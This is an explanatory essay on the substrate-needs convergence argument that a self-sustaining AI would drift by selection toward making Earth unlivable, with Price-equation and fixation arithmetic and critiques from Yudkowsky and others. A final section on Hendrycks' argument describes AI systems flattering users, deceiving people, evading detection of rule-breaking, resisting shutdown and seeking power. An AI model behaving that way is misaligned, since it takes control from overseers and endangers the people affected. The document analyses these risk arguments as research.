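# Substrate-Needs Convergence: The Evolutionary Argument That Self-Sustaining AI Cannot Stay Safe

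## The argument in nine steps and the terms it depends on

Substrate-needs convergence is an argument about what would become of a self-sustaining AI, meaning a machine system that learns and can operate, maintain and reproduce all its own parts without humans. At present, people mine the ore, refine the silicon, build the chips, run the power stations and replace worn-out parts. Advocates of the argument hold that if machines took over all of that work and kept learning, their parts would change over decades to centuries, much as living populations do. Parts whose effects happened to help produce more parts like them would become more common, and the surroundings would shift toward whatever those parts need. Because silicon hardware and human bodies need different things, the advocates conclude that the system would in time make the Earth unlivable for people, regardless of the goals its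 builders gave it or the controls they added.

Substrate here means the material a system is made of, such as silicon hardware or living tissue. Substrate needs are the physical conditions needed to produce, run and replace parts made of that material.

Most research on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals compatible with human ones, deals with an earlier stage than this argument does. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), Will Petillo lists four things the usual view requires. Developers need a reliable way to instil goals, a way to choose goals they would accept, a choice that humanity at large can accept too, and some means of stopping reckless or hostile actors from replacing the safe system with an unsafe one. Substrate-needs convergence adds that a system that starts out safe must stay safe, at scale and over the long term, a fifth requirement that its advocates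 think nobody can meet.

### Where the argument came from

Forrest Landry, a philosopher who writes about systems and design, originated the argument. An early version is the dialogue *No People as Pets*, which Roman Yen summarised for lay readers in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. The dialogue's reasoning is mostly economic. Carbon-based life and silicon-based machines would need separate environments with a barrier between them. Only the machines could maintain the barrier, and it would have to hold perfectly forever, since a single gap would let self-copying machines through. The machines would therefore need a reason to maintain it, and humans could offer none, because machines would outdo them at physical and mental work and would have no use for human reproduction. A reader replied that this restated the familiar problem that an AI will not care about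 humans unless somebody makes it care, and that building one that does might be possible.

In the later versions, the advocates accept that an AI might care, but argue that its good intentions would not last. Landry explained the mechanism in two interviews on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show in March and April 2023, *EP 181 Forrest Landry Part 1* (2023) and *EP 183 Forrest Landry Part 2* (2023). Remmelt Ellen, who runs AI safety research programmes and calls Landry a mentor, rewrote the argument for the AI safety community in *The Control Problem* (2023) and credited all the technical reasoning to Landry. Petillo then reduced it to nine steps, with editing help from Ellen, and declined to say whether it is true. Ellen returned to the biology in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025). All four writers rely on Landry's reasoning, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

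### A drift that nobody plans

Natural selection needs three conditions. The members of a population have to differ (variation), the differences have to persist or pass into copies (retention), and some differences have to make the members that have them last longer or leave more copies than others (differential success). Wherever all three hold, the population changes, even if no one intends it to. The members need not be alive, since evolution requires no DNA or cells (Open Forum, *The evolution of AI*, 2026).

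Suppose an automated factory runs two versions of the software that controls its furnaces. One version keeps the furnaces working slightly longer, and so leaves 1 percent more copies than the other each time the factory replaces its equipment. If that version begins as one copy in a thousand, it makes up about 13 percent of the total after 500 rounds of replacement and about 95 percent after 1,000. But if a checking program finds and deletes 2 percent of the favoured copies in every round, the favoured version dies out. Selection and control can oppose each other in this way, and much of the dispute over substrate-needs convergence is about which would be stronger in a system the size of an economy.

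In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry gives the example of the first living cells, none of which aimed to reproduce. Jim Rutt, the host, objected that plenty of early cells probably could not reproduce at all. Landry agreed, and replied that those cells are no longer here. Rutt then proposed a version with machines, in which ten thousand early general-purpose AI systems exist in 2050, a few happen to have a tendency to expand, and those few dominate by 2100. Landry accepted this as the argument. But this is an easy case because it starts with thousands of separate systems, whereas the advocates also apply the argument to the parts of a single system.

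Instrumental convergence, a better-known argument with a similar conclusion, holds that an AI pursuing almost any goal would find the same means useful, such as more computing hardware, and would therefore plan to acquire them. Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023), attributes this to optimisation inside the system toward explicit goals. Substrate-needs convergence comes from selection outside the system, which acts on all its parts according to needs that the system may not represent anywhere.

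This difference affects how engineers can try to prevent the outcome. To counter instrumental convergence, they can try to read a system's plans or give it goals that count against seizing resources. With selection, there may be no plan to read. Yen argues that inspecting software for dangerous intentions faces this problem because code doesn't record why it spread; the reasons lie in its past interactions with its environment. The drift also doesn't depend on great intelligence. Landry told Rutt that machines a tenth as intelligent as people would still take the form that lets them persist and reproduce, and that instrumental convergence, if it also happened, would speed things up.

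### What the terms cover

The argument's advocates have used different names for a self-sustaining AI. Ellen first called it "self-sufficient learning machinery". In Ellen's definition, "self-sufficient" means that it needs no further interaction with humans to operate and maintain its parts, which requires producing them. "Learning" means that it keeps adjusting the configuration of its parts according to outcomes in many domains. "Machinery" means that its parts are hard, stable and standardised, unlike living tissue. In 2025 Ellen switched to "fully autonomous AI" for much the same thing. Petillo writes of artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself. The argument relies mainly on the AI's ability to maintain itself.

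Ellen counts a company, or a whole economy, as fitting the description if it has automated its entire chain of production and operation and no longer needs people to maintain its parts. No single robot or mind within it has to fit the description by itself.

The definition excludes many systems. A static model, whose parameters change only when engineers update them, does not qualify. Neither does a chatbot, however capable, that runs on chips people make and repair, or a robot factory that buys its spare parts from a human supply chain. Ellen also sets aside an AI operating far off in space, as an irrelevant edge case, and one that humans keep frozen under guard, because a system that has stopped learning no longer qualifies. The claim therefore applies only if someone builds a system that meets the definition and it persists. In 2025, Ellen did not expect anyone to build one within the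 next few years, and relayed Igor Krawczuk's argument that it may never happen because the supply chains would cost too much to run, a company cannot lay off its machines in a downturn, and people cope better with surprises.

The word "artificial" causes more problems. A critic of *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that an AI which foresaw the danger could copy itself onto biological hardware. Ellen answered that a system configured like a human body, from the proteins up to the cells, would no longer be artificial. This saves the argument but limits it to one family of machines, so it would not apply to an AI that changed its material in time. A footnote in the 2025 essay goes further and calls a system unambiguously artificial if it can standardise its parts so much better than humans can that a lethal imbalance results. This definition comes close to assuming the argument's conclusion.

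Ellen uses "control" to mean control over effects in the outside world, through a repeated cycle of detecting what is happening, modelling and simulating it, comparing the result with a standard and correcting any departure. Building an AI that lets people switch it off would not be enough, because the AI could still cause harm that neither it nor anyone else was tracking. Ellen grants that all control is incomplete and asks whether the control available could at least match the control required.

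"Stays safe" refers to the AI's effects. For Ellen, a system that tries not to kill people is still unsafe if it causes their deaths. The 2025 essay asks whether there could be a sound guarantee that the chance of a self-sustaining AI causing the extinction of all humans stays below some acceptably low ceiling over the long term, which Ellen takes to be about 500 years. This standard is lenient in that a system could do terrible damage short of extinction and still pass, but the guarantee makes it strict, since few technologies come with a proven limit on their worst effects over five centuries.

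### The nine steps

With those meanings fixed, Petillo's chain runs as follows.

1. Every system, including a superintelligent one, has limits on how completely it can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
2. Machinery that changes itself, by repair, upgrade or copying, always produces some effects that it could not foresee.
3. Among those effects, some newly learned or newly assembled parts will come to act in more growth-oriented ways than the system intended.
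4. Selection favours such parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Keeping the goal-serving parts in place against this constant pressure takes more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Over time, parts and goals that most efficiently meet the parts' own needs replace all the others, in growing proportion.
7. The physical needs of silicon-based machines and of carbon-based life are fundamentally incompatible.
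8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. A self-sustaining AI will therefore give way to the pressure to expand and will in the long term destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its engineers gave it.

The argument depends mainly on steps 3, 5, 7 and 8, and most of all on step 5. Few people would deny the first two steps, that no sensor picks up everything and that every model leaves something out. Step 4 is close to a restatement of natural selection for anyone who accepts that growth-oriented parts will appear. Step 6 describes what happens if control fails and enough time passes, and step 9 is the conclusion.

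Step 3 depends on more than random damage. Petillo also includes new code that the system learns from its inputs, small differences in assembled hardware, and existing parts connected in new ways. In Petillo's comparison with cancer, the immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but a few resist and kill the body. A superintelligence might do better than an immune system because it is intelligent, or worse because it is so large and complex and because a growth-oriented part might help the whole system survive. Petillo sets that question aside as one of likelihood, but readers need the answer to judge how worried to be.

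Commenters under Petillo's post called step 5 the main crux, and Ellen agreed. One commenter accepted that some error is nearly inevitable but denied that errors have to accumulate. The commenter wrote that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by staying below the limits of what they can manage and by using backups, and that a more intelligent operator should find this easier. Petillo replied that this was an objection to step 5, not to steps 1 and 2, and conceded that the conclusion fails if step 5 is false.

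Petillo words that step very strongly, describing the gap between the control required and the control possible as a difference in kind that extra intelligence cannot close. On this view, more intelligence takes more components, which interact in more ways that nobody foresaw. The post illustrates this rather than attempting to prove it. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the chaotic movements of its atoms average out. The paths of three bodies orbiting one another are hard to predict for long because even the smallest measurement error grows. If the world that a self-sustaining AI has to manage is mostly like the gas, step 5 looks weak. If it is more like the three bodies, prediction fails, but a controller that keeps measuring and correcting does not have to predict very far ahead.

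Steps 7 and 8 are needed to get from drift to disaster, because parts could come to serve their own upkeep without hurting anybody if their needs were harmless to people. Petillo considers step 7 hardly controversial, since chip-making uses temperatures and chemicals that kill humans. Human industry also damages its environment, but people depend on that environment and so have a reason to stop. Petillo argues that machines on a different substrate would have no such reason.

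### Possible, likely or necessary

Ellen's 2023 essay distinguishes two conclusions about *p*(*T*), the chance that a self-sustaining AI will have caused human extinction within *T* years of its start. The weaker conclusion, uncontainability, is that no method can soundly establish that *p*(*T*) will stay below an acceptable limit, say one in a thousand. The stronger, convergence, is that *p*(*T*) must approach 1, or certainty, as *T* grows.

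Uncontainability concerns what people can know and guarantee, so it could be true even if the real danger were tiny. An engineer, for example, may be unable to prove that a sound bridge will stand for five centuries. Convergence is a claim about where the system is heading. Limits on prediction cannot establish it alone, because an unpredictable system might change in any direction or hardly at all. The direction has to come from selection (steps 3, 4 and 6) and the harm from incompatible needs (step 7). Convergence is the distinctive claim. Ellen knew of three AI safety researchers who had written about forms of impossibility, and all three had argued for uncontainability.

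Versions of the argument also differ in how strong a claim they make. Petillo distinguishes between showing that an argument is plausible, likely or proven, and attempts only the first. Landry told Rutt that the outcome is certain over the long term. Ellen wrote that such a system "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans". The introduction to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the series of posts that Petillo's summary opens, states that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle.

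Most readers who replied accepted only part of the argument. One of Petillo's commenters thought the case for plausibility was good but wanted a stronger argument before treating the danger as likely to matter. A commenter on *The Control Problem* valued the idea of looking past an AI's goals to its lasting physical requirements, but thought the claim of logical inevitability detracted from it. The commenter pointed out that machines could move elsewhere in the solar system and that evolution has produced symbiosis before, and concluded, "It's not an absolute syllogistic argument, it's a scenario that is plausible".

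How much a counterexample proves depends on whether the argument claims that disaster is inevitable, likely or merely possible. The critic who suggested biological hardware also proposed having many copies of the AI check one another, and keeping most of its machinery on uninhabited planets. The critic correctly noted that Ellen's claim of inevitability fails if even one such escape works. The claim that disaster is possible survives all of them, and the claim that it is likely depends on whether a real system would take one of the escapes and keep to it for centuries.

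### What the advocates want done

The advocates conclude that nobody should ever build a self-sustaining AI. Ellen argues from the precautionary principle that uncontainability is already reason enough, because there are many more ways to break the conditions people live in than to improve them, and extinction allows no second attempt. Landry argues that no engineering technique could counter the drift once it has begun, so the remaining option is to agree collectively not to begin. Petillo argues that the right policy depends on how hard the problem is. If making AI safe is easy, governments should mostly leave developers alone. If it is difficult but soluble, they should fund the search for a solution and perhaps slow development to allow more time. If it is impossible, the effort should go into stopping development. In 2023 Ellen also made a smaller request, suggesting that a few million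 dollars be spent on finding out whether a solution exists. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had bet tens of millions on technical research that assumes one does.

Only the strongest version of the argument implies that alignment research is futile. Anyone who thinks the drift is merely possible has equally good reason to be cautious about self-sustaining systems and to study how to limit the drift.

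One compromise would be for people to keep control of the factories, designs and supply chains, since the argument covers only systems that can do without people. Rutt suggested this to Landry, who thought it would work for a while. But companies and states compete, Landry replied, and each would gain by handing a little more of the work to machines, so people would gradually lose control. In the second interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry predicted that the price of human labour and thought would fall toward zero as machines do both more cheaply. Rutt was not persuaded that this had to end badly, and suggested that society could own the machines in common and cap the energy each person uses. Landry's forecast about economics and politics is not among the nine steps, so someone could accept all nine and still think that people can keep control of the supply chain.

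## Whether natural selection would act on the parts of one AI system

Natural selection works on populations, and a single AI system does not look like one. A commenter on Ellen's 2025 essay asked what it could mean for one entity to evolve, since selection seems to need competitors, some of which die out or lose ground. Another critic, replying to Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, said that today's AI systems do not consist of many entities and doubted that future ones would. The critic added that if such designs began to appear, safety researchers could steer developers away from them. On this view, the argument would not apply to a singleton, a single decision-making order with no rival strong enough to challenge it.

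### Ellen's case that one system is a population

Ellen argues that a self-sustaining AI has to keep replacing its hardware because every physical part eventually wears out, and that the machines making the replacements belong to the same system. Those machines hold different software, and they differ physically because chip-making and assembly are noisy. Some of the differences affect how long a piece of hardware lasts or how many more like it the factories build. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen concludes that variation, retention and differential success all occur inside any such system, whether it consists of rival agents or one centralised singleton.

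Ellen uses "code" broadly to mean any stable arrangement that can influence what the system builds next, including the layout of circuits and the shape of a robot's gripper. Programmers usually separate software from hardware, but Ellen points out that firmware, which manufacturers fix into a chip during production, fits neither category neatly. The claim is about variants that affect the reproduction of the hardware itself. Ellen sets aside the easy case of programs that copy themselves across existing machines, as computer viruses already do.

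This answers the commenter's question, at least as a matter of definition. A system with one set of goals can still have parts that differ, just as a company with one chief executive can have laptops that wear out at different rates. But even the light bulbs in an office building are a population in this sense, since they differ and some outlast others, and nobody expects them to evolve. The important question is how strong the selection would be, and biologists have a standard way of working that out.

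### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price showed that any change in the average of a characteristic, from one generation to the next, splits into two parts:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a score for the characteristic, *w* is fitness, a bar over a letter means the population average, and Δ means "change in". Fitness has to include both survival and copying. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines it as one plus births minus deaths, so a machine that lasts through the period without being copied and one that wears out but leaves a single replacement both score 1. The equation holds for any mode of transmission, including learning and culture, according to *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*.

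The first term, the covariance, measures selection. It is positive when members with more of the characteristic tend to leave more copies, and zero when the characteristic is unrelated to the number of copies. The second term measures transmission. It is the average difference in the characteristic between members and their copies, weighted by how many copies each member leaves.

Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 machines carry a variant with a fitness advantage, *s*, of 0.03. Following the convention in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, a machine scores 1 if it has the variant and 0 if it does not, so the average score is the variant's share, 0.1. In each replacement cycle, machines with the variant leave 1.03 copies on average and the others leave 1, so the overall average is 1.003. The covariance is then 0.1 × 1.03 − 0.1 × 1.003, or 0.0027. If copies always match their originals,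 the second term is zero. Dividing 0.0027 by 1.003 gives a change of 0.00269, so the variant's share rises from 10 percent to about 10.27 percent in one cycle.

Now suppose maintenance software restores 2.6 percent of the variant's copies to the standard version each cycle. The second term becomes −0.0027, and the variant's share stops growing. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes this kind of equilibrium as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay.

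*Price's equation made clear* describes transmission as everything that is not selection, so it covers more than copying errors and repairs. The paper also stresses that the equation does not determine in advance which of the two is larger. Their values have to come from information about the particular case. In a self-sustaining AI, deliberate redesign would count as transmission. If the system decided to convert the 900 other machines to the new variant overnight, the transmission term would be hundreds of times larger than the selection term. Biologists also disagree about where to draw the line between the terms. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses an alternative version that moves every effect of fitness into the selection term, and finds costs and benefits in each version.

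### What a nonzero advantage is worth

Ellen argues that evolution would occur almost regardless of the numbers, because a critic who denies it has to assume that no variant ever introduced into the system has a fitness advantage above zero at any time. Ellen expects at least quadrillions of variants, since large language models alone already contain trillions of adjustable numbers. Even if each variant very probably made no difference, the chance that none of them did would be practically zero. Ellen adds that engineers often get a device working by trying variations until one succeeds, which they could not do if all variations performed equally well.

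A critic can make a weaker assumption. Ellen's calculation multiplies the chances as though the variants were independent, but a single policy could affect them all. If the factories replaced every part on a fixed schedule with a copy of one master design, a part that worked unusually well would leave no more copies than a part that worked badly. The policy would not be perfect, since some parts would fail early, but it could keep most advantages close to zero at the same time.

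The engineers' experience also proves less than Ellen suggests. It shows that variants perform differently, but the engineers choose what to test for and what to keep. This is breeder selection, which a controller directs. Substrate-needs convergence depends on ecosystem selection, in which whatever persists and copies itself spreads without anyone choosing it.

Even a variant with a real advantage is often lost to chance. Genetic drift is the change in a variant's share of the population that comes from luck alone, as when a flood happens to destroy the machines that carry it. *Structural Drift* explains that the expected number of copies of a neutral variant, one with no advantage, stays the same from one generation to the next. But random fluctuations eventually lead either to every member having the variant, which biologists call fixation, or to none having it.

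New variants are especially vulnerable because they start as a single copy. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* calculates that a new mutation with a small advantage in a large population has about a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first generation, because its carrier leaves roughly one copy on average but often leaves none.

Motoo Kimura, a population geneticist, derived a formula for the chance that a variant eventually reaches fixation. In the form that *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses, for a population whose members each carry one version, it is:

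chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2*Nsp*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

*N* is the effective size of the population, roughly the number of members that contribute copies, and *p* is the variant's starting share. When *s* is zero, the chance is *p*. The table applies the formula to machines.

| Machines | Copies at the start | Fitness advantage | Chance of fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.10% |
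| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 12.9% |

The variant in the earlier example, already on 100 machines, is almost certain to take over if nothing interferes, but it would fail about 94 times in 100 if it started on only one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays on evolution Ellen criticises, gives an approximation for the one-machine case in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). The chance of taking over is about twice the variant's advantage, or 6 percent for an advantage of 3 percent. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Evolutions Are Stupid But Work Anyways* pointed out that the approximation holds only for small advantages in very large populations.

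An advantage of one in 10,000 makes almost no difference among 1,000 machines, because chance outweighs it. Among a million machines, it makes a variant 200 times as likely as a neutral one to spread to all of them. A self-sustaining AI might run billions of copies of some programs, and new variants would keep appearing, so a few would be likely to survive the early period when chance could eliminate them. Ellen is therefore probably right that some selection would occur. But a nonzero advantage could still be far too weak to matter.

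Kimura's formula also assumes that the variant's advantage stays the same and that nothing else about its lineage changes. Real lineages don't always meet these assumptions. *From Bad to Good* describes simulated populations in which mutations that initially harmed their carriers later spread to at least 95 percent of the genotypes. A variant's frequency is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful it was when it first appeared.

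Fitness is a poor guide to whether a variant is dangerous to people, because it measures only survival and copying. A bearing that wears more slowly, or a program that detects faults better, might spread through every factory on Earth without hurting anyone. The danger has to come from step 7, the conflict between what machines and people need.

### Organs, organisms and the code pool

To apply any of these formulas, one has to decide what counts as a member of the population. An animal or a bacterium can produce offspring with the help of its surroundings and perhaps a mate, but making another computer chip takes a whole production chain, so a chip is more like a kidney than an animal. A better kidney becomes common because the animals that have it leave more offspring, not because kidneys compete with livers to leave more kidneys. If there is only one AI, there is no population of AIs in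 which a better part could spread this way.

Ellen accepts that the parts of an AI would depend on one another much more rigidly than the members of a species do. The same is true inside each part, where one broken transistor can stop every other transistor in a series circuit. Ellen replies that selection would act on the code in the parts. Each part stores a small set of code, a cluster of parts stores a larger set, and all of it together forms a "code pool", analogous to a species' gene pool. Unlike an animal's genome, which a biologist can read in full from one cell, an AI's code would be spread across all its hardware. The pool would contain many versions of the code, some of which would be copied more than others.

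The way genes evolve gives some support to this reply. A gene can be copied only in a cell that thousands of other genes helped to build, yet genes still evolve. But they do so mostly because many separate bodies compete, and a gene spreads when the bodies that carry it survive and reproduce. Inside one AI, a variant could spread only by being copied more often than the alternatives in the same system. That can also happen within a body, as it does in cancer, but bodies have evolved strong defences against it.

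The unit of selection also determines how much luck matters. Complete production chains, from the mine to the finished robot, are the best candidates for machines that reproduce themselves, and there might be very few of them. If there were ten, a chain with a 3 percent advantage would have a 12.9 percent chance of replacing all the others, against 10 percent for a chain with no advantage. Software modules could number in the billions and spread in milliseconds, so even small advantages would matter. But a module gets copied only when the rest of the system copies it, so the system would have more control over which modules spread than over which production chains do.

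### Where new variants come from

People who doubt that machines would evolve often picture evolution as a slow search through random errors, most of them harmful. Ellen agrees that random errors are a poor source of improvement, particularly for code that already works in many situations. Complex organisms seem to have evolved to avoid them. Ellen compares Yudkowsky's figure of about one error per 100 million letters of DNA per generation with rates of one in a million or higher in viruses and some single-celled life. Larger organisms get much of their variety by recombining code that has already proved useful. Bacteria can also take in DNA from other bacteria, which is called horizontal transfer because the code passes between existing organisms instead of from parent to offspring.

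A self-sustaining AI would have richer sources of variation, including the newly learned code and newly connected parts that Petillo lists under step 3. Machines could also send new code to one another without waiting for the factories to build replacements. Ellen uses the parasite *Toxoplasma* to illustrate how a variant can put existing functions to new uses. It infects rats and removes their fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reaches the host in which it reproduces. The parasite uses the rat's existing brain and legs to reach the cat, so it didn't have to evolve its own way of getting there.

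Ellen admits that the comparison is flawed, because a variant inside an AI would not have to be a parasite. It might help the parts around it survive and spread along with it. Such a variant would be more like an ordinary improvement, and harder to spot by looking for damage to the system.

In a short list, *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), Ellen says one mistake is to treat evolution as an algorithm running on a computer, which a cleverer algorithm could outperform. Ellen argues that evolution works through every physical interaction between the AI's parts and their surroundings, while a control program has only its own digital processing. Another mistake is to reduce selection to selfishness among competing agents, which is how AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued evolution would shape AI.

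Learning answers the objection that useful variants would be too rare, but it also weakens the case for selection. When a learning system rewrites a module to serve its own goals, the change belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, and it may be much larger than any later change from selection.

Horizontal transfer also has mixed effects. If a new version has to compete for space machine by machine, fast transfer speeds up selection. But if the system sends the new version to every machine on the same day, it replaces the old version everywhere, and selection has no variation to act on until new differences appear. So selection depends less on how fast copies spread than on who or what decides where they go.

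### Yudkowsky's conditions for cumulative selection

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky considered a claim much like Ellen's. Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely, because limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics always create selection pressure. Yudkowsky responded by asking how strong that pressure would be, using a simple form of the Price equation.

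Corporations compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies. But a new company may resemble its parent only loosely, because much depends on who runs it. If the resemblance fades after four generations, no more than four generations of selection can build up. Bankruptcy removes some bad companies, but people designed most of the complicated features of the good ones. Yudkowsky compares this with stars. We see fewer of the stars that explode soon after forming, but the surviving stars do not pass on the traits that helped them survive.

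Nanodevices, microscopic machines that build copies of themselves, are a harder test because they could pass on digital instructions for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky argued that designers could still leave selection little variation to act on by making the devices almost identical and encrypting their instructions, so that a copying error would ruin the instructions. A fault in assembly might still pass from device to device without changing the instructions, and it might even be useful. In Yudkowsky's example, such a fault shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of one in 100 million. The devices would also use up the available material within a few generations, and if hardly any of them wore out after that, there would be no room for new ones.

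The essay ends by listing conditions that would together be enough for evolution to produce complex adaptations. Entities must replicate and vary substantially in both their characteristics and how much they reproduce, and the two must stay correlated. Offspring must inherit the characteristics faithfully over many generations, new members must often make up a significant part of the population, and all of this must continue for a long time.

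A self-sustaining AI would meet some of these conditions better than Yudkowsky's nanodevices. Its hardware wears out, so there is always room for new parts, and it can copy software faithfully. Variation is less certain. Ellen emphasises that standardised hardware works the same way wherever and whenever a factory makes it, and an engineer trying to keep selection weak would want the same uniformity. Ellen would reply that noise in production always leaves some differences, but Yudkowsky's example of a fault with an advantage of one in 100 million shows that a difference can give very little advantage.

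A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a better point in the advocates' favour, which is that a disaster might need only a single mutation, even if complex adaptations may need all those conditions. The commenter imagined nanodevices that replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation disabled the circuit in one device, its descendants could multiply without limit. This danger is real and would not take centuries of evolution, but it is a familiar kind of engineering failure, which designers can foresee and protect against with more than one circuit. The example gives no reason to expect a steady drift in one direction.

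### Ellen's five objections

In a footnote to *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen lists five mistakes in Yudkowsky's posts on evolution. The most persuasive criticism is that Yudkowsky neglects the reuse of existing functions and assumes that evolution builds from scratch with new mutations. *Evolutions Are Stupid* does reason this way. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to organisms that also have gene A. While just 1 percent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent, and its chance of spreading is about 0.1 percent. So A has to become common first, which can take a thousand generations. An AI trained on human work would have many useful functions from the start, so a variant that depended on them would not have to wait for them to spread. Yudkowsky's estimates of how slowly complex adaptations evolve therefore do not apply to such a system.

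Ellen also says that Yudkowsky overlooked how fast digital code can spread. That is a fair criticism of any argument that machines must evolve slowly because animals do. It is a weaker criticism of the essay on nanodevices, which copy themselves in under 17 minutes. Yudkowsky's argument there depends on a lack of useful variation and a lack of room for new devices, and faster copying would not provide either.

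Another complaint is that Yudkowsky missed the close connection between learning inside an AI and selection outside it. But the passage on corporations does discuss such a connection, with human designers doing the learning, and credits them with most of the result. One critic of Ellen made the same point more directly, saying that engineering visibly works much faster than selection.

Ellen answered by comparing a camera with an eye. The camera may take sharper pictures, but it does not clean itself or heal when scratched, because its designers had only a few aims, whereas the eye evolved under selection from everything it encountered. This is a good reason to think selection could produce traits that designers had not considered, but it does not show that selection would override the designers' decisions about the traits they had considered.

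The objection about context is correct as biology, but it creates a problem for Ellen. Yudkowsky assigns a gene a fixed advantage, such as 3 percent, whereas real advantages depend on circumstances. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious disease, so the gene helps people in some places and only harms them in others. A trait that is usually a slight handicap might save the few who have it in an exceptional drought. But if advantages keep changing, characteristics have no persistent correlation with reproduction, and selection favors different ones at different times. For the drift to have a direction, something has to stay constant while circumstances change. Advocates propose that the hardware's substrate needs stay constant.

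Ellen's remaining objection is that evolution can store information outside organisms, in the changes they make to their surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. A factory's layout could likewise influence what gets built there long after the machines that designed it have worn out. Substrate-needs convergence relies on this idea, since it predicts that the parts of an AI will gradually reshape the world in ways that suit them.

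Yudkowsky's essay contains a problem for that prediction that Ellen's list does not address. Selection depends on relative fitness. A gene that leads its bearer to save the whole species from extinction does not become more common as a result, because everyone without it benefits just as much. Similarly, suppose a software variant causes an AI to dry the air over a whole continent, which slows corrosion in every machine there. All the variants on the continent gain equally, so the one responsible does not increase its share. It would increase only if the benefit went mainly to its own carriers, for example if the machines in one region dried the air around themselves and then built more of their own kind. A very large system might well have regions separate enough for this to happen, and many local changes could add up to a global one, as they do with pollution. But each local change would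 first have to benefit the variant that caused it more than its rivals.

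## The related argument that competition among AI systems selects for selfishness

A better-known evolutionary argument starts with rival companies and states building and using many AI systems, and predicts that competition will favour the systems that spread at people's expense. This argument does not depend on whether the parts of one AI system form a population. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the fullest statement of it. Biologists and philosophers have since debated it, and most of them think people could keep AI safe by controlling which systems reproduce. Substrate-needs convergence holds that any such control must eventually fail.

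### From competition to selfishness

The argument's two premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build unselfish agents, but Hendrycks expects less scrupulous rivals to displace them.

The same three conditions that Ellen uses, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin, support the first premise. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Retention requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, so it holds even when engineers train a model from scratch, if they reuse old designs and data. Fitness will differ because users adopt some systems and abandon others.

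The traits that help a system spread are not always good ones. Being useful helps, but so does merely seeming useful, for example by telling users what they already believe. A company is more likely to keep a system that has become entangled in its daily work than one it can easily switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Hendrycks also suggests that AI systems might pass through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime.

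People would still choose which systems to keep in the early stages, but Hendrycks argues that competition will stop them from choosing safely. In his account, supervisors check less after months without an error. They set vaguer goals, then hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because firms that refuse fall behind. The history of AI offers some support. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. The systems that replaced such programs can do far more, but they learn for themselves and their makers understand them less well.

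The second premise depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks applies the word to any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for instance, kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon disappear.

This definition is so broad that it often covers an AI that simply automates a task and leaves someone without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies the definition to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. The claim that selection favours selfishness is easy to accept in this sense, but much of what it predicts is then ordinary automation. The alarming conclusion requires systems that deceive people, resist shutdown and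 seek power, and the case for those traits relies more on the comparison with animals.

Animals also help one another, so Hendrycks considers whether the same causes would lead AI to help people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and people would have little to offer a much more capable AI. Kin selection favours helping relatives when the benefit to them, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds what the helper loses. AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to humans. Group selection would favour groups that include people only if people made those groups more effective. A highly intelligent AI might become moral by reasoning, but this would protect people only if moral truths can be discovered by reasoning, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them.

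Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that the case is entirely verbal, although biology and economics are full of formal models that could test it. Even a crude model shows that the argument depends on whether enforcement outweighs the advantage of bending the rules. Suppose that in each round of competition, agents that bend the rules spread 4 percent faster than agents that obey them, but inspectors catch and withdraw 3 percent of the rule-benders. The rule-benders' relative fitness is 1.04 × 0.97, or about 1.009, so they become more common. If inspectors catch 5 percent, it falls to 0.988 and they die out.

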